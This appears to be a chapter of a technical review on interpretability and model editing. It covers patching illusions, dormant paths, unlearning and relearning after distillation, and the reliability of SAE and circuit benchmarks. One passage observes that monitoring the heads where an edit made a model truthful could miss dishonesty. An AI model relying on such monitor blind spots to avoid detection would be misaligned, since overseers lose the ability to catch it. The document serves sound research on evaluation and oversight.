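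3. An edit that gives the oracle's outputs must change whatever the oracle changes.

If all three are true, the edit acts on the right mechanism. The first can be true by construction, and a parity test provides evidence for the second. The third is an assumption about the network that is often false. A network may have several routes to the same output, including some it never uses in ordinary runs. We can't tell which route an edit took from parity of outputs, the first of the four levels described earlier.

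### A path the network does not normally use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a counterexample small enough to work out by hand. Their network takes a number $x$, computes the activation $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs

$$y = 0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3 = x$$

The first number in the activation varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it were not always zero. Only the third carries the input to the output.

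Suppose the input is 1 and the edit should make the network behave as if it were 5. The activations for the two inputs are $h = (1, 0, 1)$ and $h' = (5, 0, 5)$. A subspace patch replaces only the part of the activation that lies along a chosen direction $v$ of length 1:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + \big(v \cdot (h' - h)\big)\, v$$

The vector $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ combines the disconnected number with the dormant one. The activations differ by $(4, 0, 4)$, whose component along $v$ is $4/\sqrt{2}$. The patch therefore adds $(2, 2, 0)$, which gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$.

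| What the patch replaces | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The whole activation (the oracle) | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The first number | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The part along $v$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching the first or second number alone does nothing, but patching along their combination matches the oracle's output. The patch reads the difference between the inputs from the first number and writes it into the second. The third number, which normally determines the output, is still 1. The match holds for every pair of inputs, so testing more inputs would not expose the problem. Adding a second output that copies the third number would expose it, because that output would be 5 under the oracle and 1 under the edit.

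Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small's circuit for identifying indirect objects. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn a direction that was supposed to hold the order of the two names, so patching it should make the model prefer the wrong name. They learned one direction inside an MLP that earlier research had found unimportant to the task, and another in the residual stream at the same layer. They then removed the part of each direction that has no effect on later computation. For the MLP, this is the part that the next weight matrix maps to zero. For the residual stream, they approximated it as the part that has no effect on the three main name mover heads.

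| Patch | Reduction in preference for the right name | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average. The direction in the MLP gets most of its effect from a part that cannot affect the output by itself, as in the small network. The effect of the direction in the residual stream barely depends on such a part. Many directions of the first kind can exist in this MLP because it has 3,072 hidden activations and the next weight matrix reduces them to 768 numbers, ignoring at least three quarters of the dimensions.

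### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this an "interpretability illusion", because the patch seems to find a variable the model uses but actually creates one. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The seven authors, five of whom had helped develop DAS, agree that such directions are probably common in MLPs but regard them as ordinary facts about the geometry of a network's activations.

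Wu and colleagues mainly argue that a faithful direction can fail the test. In the small network, both sides treat the third number, with direction $(0, 0, 1)$, as faithful. Removing its ignored part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. When Wu and colleagues patched along this remainder, the output rose from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so by the test's standard the faithful direction is also an illusion.

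This result depends on the length of the remainder. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and the remainder is shorter. After rescaling, the patched activation is $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and the output is 5, so the faithful direction passes. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this example it removes the loss. The suspect direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ then passes as well, so the rescaled test doesn't distinguish the two directions. This happens because the network's output depends only on $2h_2 + h_3$, which makes the two remainders identical after rescaling. The small network is therefore evidence that a misleading patch is possible, but it can't be used to check whether this test detects one.

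Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the small network are artificial. If we describe the same activations using rotated axes, the suspect direction becomes the faithful one. They argue that a real model is different because the rotation would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream, two separate components that seem to have different functions. They also found misleading directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, and such a direction is unlikely to reveal anything the MLP had learned.

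Wu and colleagues make a stronger case about the experiments. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. They point out that lowering a name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would cut the model's preference by about 50% without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components in this circuit contribute to the answer, so a single one can matter without changing it. That is reasonable for studying a circuit, but patching the whole residual stream changed the answer in 54.8% of cases. The MLP direction is therefore evidence of a dormant path, but not of an edit that reached parity through one.

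A second experiment came closer to parity. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions that made the model answer "Rome" instead of "Paris" for the Eiffel Tower, and similar directions for other facts. The effect disappeared when they removed the ignored part of each direction or patched the whole MLP activation. But they learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. As Wu and colleagues point out, such a direction may only return the other prompt's answer and would probably fail on other facts.

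### Planted paths in language models

Makelov's small network has activations that never occur in ordinary use, such as $(3, 2, 1)$. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that edits to language models often produce unusual activations too. This can happen when an edit combines parts of two ordinary activations. Suppose a model's ordinary activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found unusual activations with DAS, SAE reconstructions and patches based on average differences. Some are harmless because later layers ignore them, while others may activate hidden paths.

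In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful edits used a hidden path. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore planted paths in four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B. The basic path consists of extra units that become active only when a certain combination of activations exceeds its highest value on any benchmark prompt, so the models behave normally on those prompts. After a successful edit, they switched the planted path off. If the answer changed back, the edit had worked through the planted path, which is the wrong route.

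DAS readily found the planted paths. In one task, the model had to choose between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". For three of the four types of path, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on this task worked mostly through the planted path. DAS rewards only the right output, so it doesn't penalize shortcuts. On GPT-2, adding a penalty for unusual activations in later layers reduced the share of successes that worked mostly through the planted path from nearly all to under 5%.

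To check whether an edit depended on unusual activity, Liu and Chen reran each edited model with its later MLP neurons limited to the ranges they have in ordinary runs that give the same answer. If the model's preference mostly disappeared, the edit probably did depend on unusual activity. This check worked better than measuring how far the edited activation lies from ordinary ones. On the pronoun task, two such distance measures did worse than guessing, because edits that used planted paths tended to lie closer to ordinary activations than other successful edits did. The rerun check was much less reliable on the fourth type of path, in which every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

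When Liu and Chen applied the check to the original models, at most 0.8% of successful edits in GPT-2 and the Pythia models depended on out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, they forced DAS to avoid the directions most likely to hold the real variable. DAS still found edits that worked on subject-verb agreement, and about 30% of these depended on out-of-range activity. The low figures for the other models suggest that obvious hidden paths are rare in them, but the check could have missed paths of the fourth type.

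### The best edit at a random location

An edit can also match the desired behaviour without using a dormant path, because many parts of a model can control the same behaviour. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested this with truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method trained a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones, then added a fixed vector to the output of each of the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. Each vector was based on the average difference between true and false answers.

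When Wang and Veitch applied the same method to 16 random sets of 16 heads, the results were clearly worse than for the chosen heads. But the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the edit, so it might calculate poor edits for the other heads. A fair comparison needs the best edit available at each location.

Wang and Veitch looked for it by training. For each question $x$, they had a true answer $y^+$ and a false answer $y^-$. If $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability for an answer and $\pi$ the edited model's, training minimises

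$$\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)\,/\,\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi(y^- \mid x)\,/\,\pi_0(y^- \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2$$

The logarithm measures how much the edit has shifted the model from the false answer towards the true one. The constant $\tau$ (unrelated to the tolerance in a parity test) sets the target for this shift, so training doesn't push the model further and further. To restrict the edit to a set of heads $H$ in a layer, they changed the layer's output $r$ to

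$$r_{\text{edited}} = r + (a \cdot o) \sum_{h \in H} W_h b_h$$

Here $o$ contains the outputs of all heads in the layer, and $W_h$ is the weight matrix that maps head $h$'s output into the residual stream. The learned parameters are $b_h$, the vector added at each chosen head, and $a$, which sets how strongly it is added on a given input. For comparison, the researchers also trained an edit with no restriction on the heads and treated its result as the best achievable.

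They scored each edited model by multiplying its average truthfulness by its average informativeness, as judged by other language models. The trained edit at the 16 chosen heads did about as well as the unrestricted edit, but trained edits at the random sets of heads were often just as good, so the match is not strong evidence that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads. When the researchers tried 24 random heads one at a time, edits at five of them matched the unrestricted edit, and none of those five heads had an accurate probe.

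The single-head result is slightly less extreme than it sounds, because the edit writes to only one head but $a$ can use the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. The scores are also averages over generated answers, so two edits with equal scores might produce different answers to many questions. And the chosen heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions. Still, if five random heads out of 24 work, success at one head is very weak evidence that the model ordinarily uses that head to be truthful.

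### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps an engineer choose where to edit it. It used causal tracing, the method that ROME's developers used to choose a layer. Causal tracing adds noise to the word vectors of the subject, then restores the original activations in a few layers and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. In the Space Needle example, noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The layers where restoring the activations brings the probability back are supposed to contain the fact.

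The researchers traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and used ROME to replace each one at several different layers. They scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved. At layer 6, the layer usually edited with ROME in this model, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

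Part of the reason is that ROME almost always worked. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods, measures and models. They also designed a task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, in which the edit had to make the model give the true answer despite the noise. Tracing predicted success on this task, but always editing the same early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

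Dormant paths offer an explanation. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an activation edit along a single direction. When they removed the part of that direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, the activation edit achieved less than 0.1% of the possible increase. A ROME edit can therefore succeed by creating a new path through an MLP, whether or not that MLP held the original fact. This also helps explain why ROME can change an answer without changing its implications, since the rest of the model may still use the old fact.

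### Matching an oracle and relearning

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* tests the third premise on a whole model. It trains a model to match an oracle's outputs almost perfectly, including on the subject the model was supposed to forget, and then checks whether the model and the oracle respond to further training in the same way.

They did this in two settings. In the first, the aim was to remove Korean from a 100-million-parameter model trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean. The oracle had the same design but was trained only on the English. In the second, the aim was to remove multiplication and division from a 300-million-parameter model that had learned all four arithmetic operations. The oracle learned only addition and subtraction, and both models were also trained on English text.

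In each setting, two "student" models learned to match the oracle through distillation, which trains a student to reproduce another model's next-token probabilities. One student started as the model that already had the unwanted ability, and the other started with random weights. The training text included the unwanted subject, so the students in the language setting trained on Korean text but learned to predict it as badly as the oracle did. Both students' KL divergence from the oracle fell close to zero.

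The researchers then trained both students and the oracle on the unwanted subject for 500 steps. They repeated this with ten learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.001, and recorded the best performance any rate achieved at each point in training. This imitates someone trying to recover the ability who can choose the most effective learning rate.

The student that started with the unwanted ability recovered it much faster than the oracle learned it, while the student that started with random weights learned it at about the same speed as the oracle. This happened in both settings and at every learning rate. Since both students had learned to give nearly the same outputs, the most likely explanation is that training the first student to match the oracle changed how it used the ability but left much of the ability in its weights.

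The first student had also trained for longer in total, which might have made it a faster learner in general. The other two models provide evidence against this. In the language setting, they relearned at similar speeds, although the random student had seen both the English and the Korean text and the oracle had seen only the English. A better control would be a student that had trained for just as long on a third language before matching the oracle. The experiment also doesn't show where the ability remained or whether an unusual prompt would have elicited it from the first student.

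The result suggests a way to remove an ability without an oracle. The researchers used three existing methods to suppress the ability, then distilled each suppressed model into a new one with random weights. The new models relearned more slowly than the suppressed ones, and some came close to the oracle. The outcome depended on how well the suppression worked. In arithmetic, the weakest of the three methods left the model with only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80% for the best, and its distilled model was also less resistant to relearning.

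Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. They call this method UNDO. It shrinks the suppressed model's weights $\theta$ and adds random noise $N$:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

A larger $\alpha$ destroys more of the original model, which slows relearning but increases the computation needed for the repair. A recovery score measures resistance to relearning, with the suppressed model at 0 and the retrained oracle at 1. At its strongest, UNDO matched the oracle's resistance with 60% to 80% of the computation needed for retraining and required labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

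UNDO's results were less impressive on Gemma-2-2B, a larger model that the researchers had not trained. UNDO slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity, but lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by an average of 4.88%. Other methods achieved a similar balance between slowing relearning and preserving general knowledge. The researchers suspect that they repaired the model with too little text, since they used only 0.015% of the amount used in its original training.

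Newer methods also make relearning harder without a new model. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that adding a technique called MCU to existing unlearning methods lowered accuracy after relearning on all three of its datasets. But lower accuracy by itself doesn't show parity, because a model that never had the knowledge can learn it too.

### When the goal is control

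An engineer may reasonably say that the route doesn't matter if the edited model behaves correctly. Makelov and colleagues accept this for fact editing, because an edit is supposed to change the model and can do so by creating a new path. They consider it a mistake, however, to conclude that the fact was stored where the edit worked. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, similarly concludes that an SAE feature can be useful for control even if the explanation of it is wrong. Grant and colleagues add that whether an unusual activation is harmful depends on the claim someone wants to make.

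This reply is right about the outputs that the test covers. A company that runs a model on its own servers and only wants the model to give a new address for its head office has little reason to care which MLP supplies the address. Requiring edits to use the original mechanism could rule out the most reliable edit.

But control usually has to extend to inputs that nobody has tested, and there the route can matter. In Makelov's small network, the patch along $v$ works only because the first number always equals the third. The output does not depend on the first number, so training on the output would not keep them equal. Suppose that on a new kind of input the activation is $(9, 0, 5)$. Patching the whole activation into $(1, 0, 1)$ gives the correct output of 5. Patching along $v$ gives $(5, 4, 1)$ and an output of 9, even though the two edits agreed on every earlier input.

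An edit's effect may also have to survive further training. If a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune it, and a model that only matches the oracle's outputs may quickly recover a dangerous ability. The same model might be adequate if users could only send it prompts and the developer never trained it again. A developer who plans to release the weights should fine-tune both the edited model and the oracle to relearn the ability, using several learning rates and enough steps to compare how quickly each model improves.

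An edit that works well enough to control a model's behaviour can still be a poor guide to where to monitor it. Wang and Veitch point out that edits in completely unrelated places can change the same behaviour. If a developer tried to detect dishonesty by watching the heads where an edit made the model truthful, those heads could look normal while the model's answers changed.

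## Whether the scores recognise the right answer

A benchmark is a poor guide to edits if the correct edit would score badly on it. When researchers know the ground truth, they can check for this by submitting the correct answer and seeing whether it gets the top score. Yang and Yeung did this for unlearning by putting their retrained reference through its own test, which it failed in 44 of 45 cells. In 2026, other researchers ran similar checks on the scores used for SAEs and circuits, and several popular scores did badly.

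### Two scores based on removing latents

Researchers usually compare SAE designs with SAEBench, a suite of automated scores. The designs often differ in only one detail, so a small difference in score can determine which one other researchers build on. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of these scores. Two of them, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), are automated tests based on SHIFT that evaluate an SAE by removing some of its latents.

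Like the SHIFT experiment, SCR starts with a probe that has learned to use a misleading clue, such as gender when predicting profession. It finds the $N$ latents whose average strength differs most between men and women, sets them to zero and tests the probe on balanced data. It then computes a recovery score from the probe's accuracy, using a probe trained on data without the misleading clue as the oracle.

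TPP has no oracle. It trains one probe for each of four professions and finds the $N$ latents whose removal most reduces one probe's accuracy. The score is that reduction minus the average reduction for the other three probes. If removing the latents for "nurse" lowers the nurse probe's accuracy by 30 percentage points and the others' by 5 on average, TPP is 0.25. Both scores normally use $N = 10$, but SAEBench also reports them for values from 2 to 500.

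SCR's oracle shows how accurate the probe could be, but not whether the SAE with the higher score has learned the model's features more accurately. Nobody can check that in a language model, because the true features are unknown.

### A perfect SAE that did not win

Chanin therefore moved the test to SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. The audit used 35 SAEs, covering five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Each had the benchmark's usual 4,096 latents, and Chanin assumed that they would mostly learn the 4,096 most common features. The audit also included three deliberately damaged SAEs, two with random weights and one with the right directions assigned to the wrong latents.

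The last entry was a perfect SAE. Its directions were the true directions of the 4,096 most common features, and its latents always had the true strengths. It scored 1 on both ground-truth measures, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) for directions and F1 for when the latents are active, so a sound benchmark should rank it first.

For the synthetic version of SCR, Chanin chose pairs of features that could occur together and trained a probe on samples that contained both or neither, so the probe could use one feature to predict the other. For TPP, Chanin replaced the four professions with sets of four features that had the same parent.

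At the standard setting of 10 latents, SCR ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The table shows the rank correlation between each score and MCC across the trained SAEs, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

| Latents removed | SCR | TPP, common features | TPP, features the SAEs have no room for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.65 | −0.03 | +0.42 |
| 100 | −0.15 | +0.46 | +0.75 |
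| 500 | −0.64 | +0.60 | +0.71 |

With 500 latents removed, better SAEs tended to get lower SCR scores. TPP showed almost no relation to MCC at its standard setting. It tracked MCC better with more latents removed, but then its correlation with F1 was −0.49. The last column was meant as a negative control, since an SAE's score on features it has no room for should have little relation to its quality. But TPP tracked quality better on those features than on the ones the SAEs were supposed to have learned.

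SCR may fail because it removes the same number of latents from every SAE. A perfect SAE holds the misleading feature in a single latent, so when SCR removes ten, most of them represent something else, and losing them may damage the probe. A worse SAE may spread the feature over several latents and benefit from removing all ten. Removing 500 latents, about an eighth of the dictionary, is hardly a targeted edit for any of these SAEs.

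The correlation of +0.65 means that SCR with 10 latents can roughly sort ordinary SAEs. But repeatedly improving an SAE's SCR score could move it away from the true features, since 11 imperfect SAEs score higher than the perfect one.

SCR also depends on details that should not matter. Training the probe in batches of 64 examples instead of 16 lowered SCR's correlation with MCC from 0.79 to 0.54 when the perfect and damaged SAEs were included. Among trained SAEs, the correlation was +0.90 on one variant of the synthetic data and −0.10 on another. Chanin considers this difference too large to be noise from the choice of tasks, but each figure comes from only five SAEs, and a random ranking of five would give a correlation of at least +0.90 about 4% of the time.

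### Noise and training time

Some of these scores are also too noisy for a single comparison. Chanin scored the same SAE for Gemma-2-2B five times, changing only the random seed. If those five scores have a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two SAEs scored once each must exceed about $3.93s$ to be significant at the 5% level. The multiplier is large because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$.

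| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL's combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

The difference in TPP score needed to distinguish two SAEs is larger than the first SAE's score, so the second could score twice as high by chance.

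Chanin also followed four SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens. With 500 latents removed, SCR and TPP fell as training went on, and SCR fell for two of the four SAEs even at its standard setting. This is weaker evidence than the perfect SAE being outscored, because it depends on longer training bringing an SAE closer to the model's true features, and the synthetic results described earlier showed that an SAE can reconstruct better while having worse features.

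In a harder test, Chanin trained four very similar designs three times each. On both SCR and TPP with 10 latents, each of the three rounds had a different winner. If winners were random, this would happen about 38% of the time on each score, so it proves little by itself. But an analysis of the sources of variation found that only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the designs. Four of those measured basic properties such as reconstruction, and the other three were RAVEL's combined score and two versions of sparse probing.

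### A score that works, and what it misses

Sparse probing picks the few latents most informative about a concept and trains a simple classifier on them. The more reliable version, from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), uses 113 datasets instead of the five in the original SAEBench test.

In the synthetic test, sparse probing tracked the quality of the SAEs fairly well. With 16 latents, its correlation with MCC was +0.49 for single features and +0.87 for combinations of two or three. On features the SAEs had no room for, the correlations were close to zero, as they should be. The main weakness was that accuracy on single features hit a ceiling, with almost every trained SAE above 99% even though their MCC scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

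Sparse probing has a more serious limitation for editing, because it uses only the strengths of the latents and ignores their directions, which determine what an edit does. Chanin took an SAE for Gemma-2-2B and shuffled the directions among the latents. Each latent was still active on the same text, but changing it now moved the activation in another latent's direction.

| Score | Original SAE | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
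|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| RAVEL's combined score | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Sparse probing did not detect the damage, but the three scores based on edits fell sharply. A dictionary meant for editing should therefore be tested with an edit-based score as well. RAVEL is the least noisy of the three, but Chanin could not check it against the perfect SAE because RAVEL requires a real language model that answers questions about cities and countries.

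### SAEs with random parts

RAVEL can detect an SAE with entirely random weights, but it is less reliable at detecting one that is only partly random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some parts held at random values. In the first version, the latents' directions stayed random, and training could change only the weights that determine when each latent is active. In the second, training could change the directions and each latent's activation threshold, but the other weights that determine when it is active stayed random. In the third, training could change the directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

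The third version scored 0.73 on RAVEL, compared with 0.72 for a fully trained SAE. This version isn't very random, though Korznikov and colleagues present the result as a random baseline matching a trained SAE. A direction of length 1 that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a component of length 0.6 at right angles to that starting point, and training can point that component anywhere within the remaining dimensions. That leaves a lot of room for learning, because two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

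In the stricter versions, SAEs with fixed random directions scored between 0.57 and 0.62, and the one with fixed random responses scored 0.63. These scores are below 0.72 but well above the 0.29 that Chanin measured for an SAE with all its weights random, although the two studies used different SAEs. RAVEL learns which latents to transfer from one city to another, and with 73,728 latents available, it can apparently find a useful combination even when no single direction is meaningful. A score of 0.6 is poor evidence that the latents correspond to the model's own features.

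The comparison with an oracle edit on the indirect object task separated random directions from learned ones more clearly, perhaps because it allowed only a few changes per edit, so combinations of changes were less likely to score well by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran a synthetic test with 3,200 features, some far more common than others, in 100 dimensions. Each SAE had 3,200 latents, and a feature counted as found if a latent's direction had a cosine of at least 0.8 with it. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three found only 7% to 9% of the features, while the fourth, a top-k SAE, found 43%. Almost all the features found were common.

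Reconstruction would pass the check here, since a perfect SAE, with the true features at their true strengths, would explain 100% of the variance. But the scores that real SAEs get don't reliably show how many features they found. An explained variance of 71% is compatible with having found either 7% or 43% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

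### Association and effect

SCR can also remove the wrong latents. It removes those most strongly associated with the misleading clue, but a latent can be associated with the clue and have almost no effect on it. A low score might therefore reflect a bad choice of latents from a good dictionary.

Guo and colleagues studied this gap between association and effect. In their example about the language people speak in Turkey, the latent ranked first of 39 by association barely changed the answer, while the latent that raised the probability of "Turkish" ranked 23rd.

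In Makelov's small network, an extreme case, the first number always equals the output. A linear probe would therefore predict that raising this number by 1 raises the output by 1, but changing it alone doesn't affect the output.

Guo and colleagues proved that this can happen with any measure of association. Observed prompts reveal how the output varies only along the directions in which their activations differ. Two models could have the same activations and outputs on every observed prompt but respond differently to an edit that moves the activation in a new direction. Any statistic calculated from those activations and outputs would be the same for both models, so it cannot determine the size or even the sign of the edit's effect.

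In their experiments, almost all of a typical edit pointed in such a new direction. This is partly because they compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, and eleven activations can differ along at most ten directions. Larger groups would cover more directions, but a language model's activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

Guo and colleagues got the missing information from gradients, which they used to estimate an edit's effect, much as SAGE does for connections. They compared these estimates with what linear probes predicted on GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B. For latents chosen by association, the estimated effect of a small edit was typically 2.8% to 4.6% as large as the probe predicted.

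They then ablated single latents and checked whether the output moved in the predicted direction. Among ablations that had any effect, gradients were right 91% to 97% of the time and probes 17% to 35%. The probes scored below 50% partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. They used only the last token, where many of the latents were never active, so they predicted that ablating those latents would change nothing.

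The researchers pushed the activation along each latent's direction by an amount based on the latent's highest observed strength. Across the four models, the gradient estimate identified the latent with the largest effect in 16 of 28 cases, compared with three for the association score and one for the probe. The gradient estimate was less reliable for larger edits, and when the edit was five times larger, it was off by more than half for most latents.

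An edit that has a large effect may still have the wrong one. Guo and colleagues measured how far an edit moved the output, but had no oracle to show how far it should have moved. An engineer could use gradients to find latents worth editing, but would still need to compare the edit's result with the oracle's result.

### When a worse circuit gets the better score

Circuit scores have a similar problem. Researchers usually test a circuit by measuring its faithfulness, which is how closely the output matches the full model's when every signal from outside the circuit is replaced. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the worse of two circuits of the same size can score higher on faithfulness.

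They measured faithfulness, $F$, as minus the KL divergence of the circuit's output from the full model's, so higher is better. They judged quality by a second measure, $Q$, which for most tasks is how often the circuit gives the full model's answer on held-out prompts. If $B$ is the better circuit by this standard and $W$ the worse one, a misranking occurs when

$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B)$$

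Equal sizes matter because a larger circuit would tend to preserve more of the model's behaviour simply by leaving more of the model in place.

Geng and colleagues used ten InterpBench tasks, where the circuit is known, and four tasks in ordinarily trained models, including the indirect object task, where earlier studies had identified a circuit by hand. They created rival circuits by replacing part of each reference circuit, from one component up to 75% of the circuit, with components from outside it. They also ran four circuit-discovery algorithms 30 times on every task and compared the circuits each one produced.

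The signals from outside the circuit were taken from other prompts (resampling), averaged over many prompts, or set to zero. The table gives the percentage of pairs that faithfulness misranked.

| Pairs compared | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference circuit and an altered version, all tasks | 3.4 | 7.8 | 29.1 |
| Two altered versions, all tasks | 3.7 | 8.3 | 33.0 |
| Two circuits from the same algorithm, InterpBench | 8.7 | 12.0 | 28.9 |
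| Two circuits from the same algorithm, ordinarily trained models | 18.0 | 27.6 | 41.2 |

The most striking errors came from zeroing. In one InterpBench task, the researchers made 30 circuits by replacing three quarters of the known circuit's connections. These circuits gave the full model's answer about 11% of the time on average, compared with 99.9% for the known circuit, yet all 30 received higher faithfulness scores than the known circuit. Since zeroing is already known to disrupt InterpBench's circuits, this example is stronger evidence about zeroing than about faithfulness in general.

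Resampling is the fairer test, and its errors were usually small. An altered circuit scored better than the known InterpBench circuit in 50 of 1,769 comparisons, and in all 50 it was less than 5 percentage points worse. Larger errors occurred in comparisons between two altered circuits. Resampling misranked 4,787 of these comparisons in InterpBench, and in 1,138 of them the circuit that scored better was in fact worse by at least 5 points.

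The 18.0% for circuits from discovery algorithms also needs some care, because Geng and colleagues set no minimum difference in $Q$ for these comparisons. They tested each circuit on 100 prompts with three sets of replacement signals, which gives 300 answers in a task with one answer per prompt. When faithfulness chose the worse circuit in the ordinarily trained models, each algorithm's average loss was between 0.9 and 2.0 points, or roughly three to six answers. A new set of prompts might reverse the order of some of these pairs.

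Geng and colleagues tried two other formulas for faithfulness, but neither solved the problem. One used the difference in scores between right and wrong answers, and the other used the difference in probabilities. For circuits from discovery algorithms in the ordinarily trained models, all three formulas ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, counting each kind of replacement separately. In 144 of those, the loss was at least 5 points.

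### Restoring the original signals

Geng and colleagues attribute the problem to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit keep working during the test, but some of their inputs come from outside the circuit and have changed. A circuit may then get a higher faithfulness score because it handles the replacement signals well, even if it reproduces the model's answers less well.

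To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which $Q$ differed by at least 0.5 points and the error also appeared on held-out prompts. They then restored some of the full model's signals outside the circuits, leaving the circuits unchanged. For each pair, they tried ten random selections of signals at each of five sizes. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection made faithfulness rank the two circuits correctly on both the original and the held-out prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections they had defined was enough.

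This shows that the replacement signals can determine which circuit scores higher. It is weaker evidence that the original signals correct the score, because the search had up to 50 chances to reverse each ranking. The natural control is to run the same search on pairs that faithfulness ranked correctly. If it reversed those just as easily, the result would show that the rankings are fragile, not that the original signals favour better circuits. Restored signals can also give a circuit information it could not have computed itself, so Geng and colleagues do not propose restoration as a new way to score circuits.

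### What counts as better

We can call these rankings wrong only if we accept $Q$ as the standard. Geng and colleagues always measured $Q$ under resampling, so it is itself a test with replaced signals. For most tasks, it also depends only on the top answer. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.52 and "John" 0.48. A circuit that gives 0.49 and 0.51 has a KL divergence of only 0.002 nats from the full model, but its top answer is wrong. A second circuit that gives 0.95 and 0.05 has the right top answer, but a divergence of 0.77 nats. On this prompt, $Q$ ranks the second circuit higher, while a parity test based on probabilities would rank the first higher.

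The reference circuits don't always score best on this measure either. On a task about completing Python documentation, the reference circuit from earlier research gave the full model's answer only 34% of the time, and three of the four algorithms found circuits that did better on average. The reference circuit may be incomplete, or the other circuits may reach the same answers in a different way.

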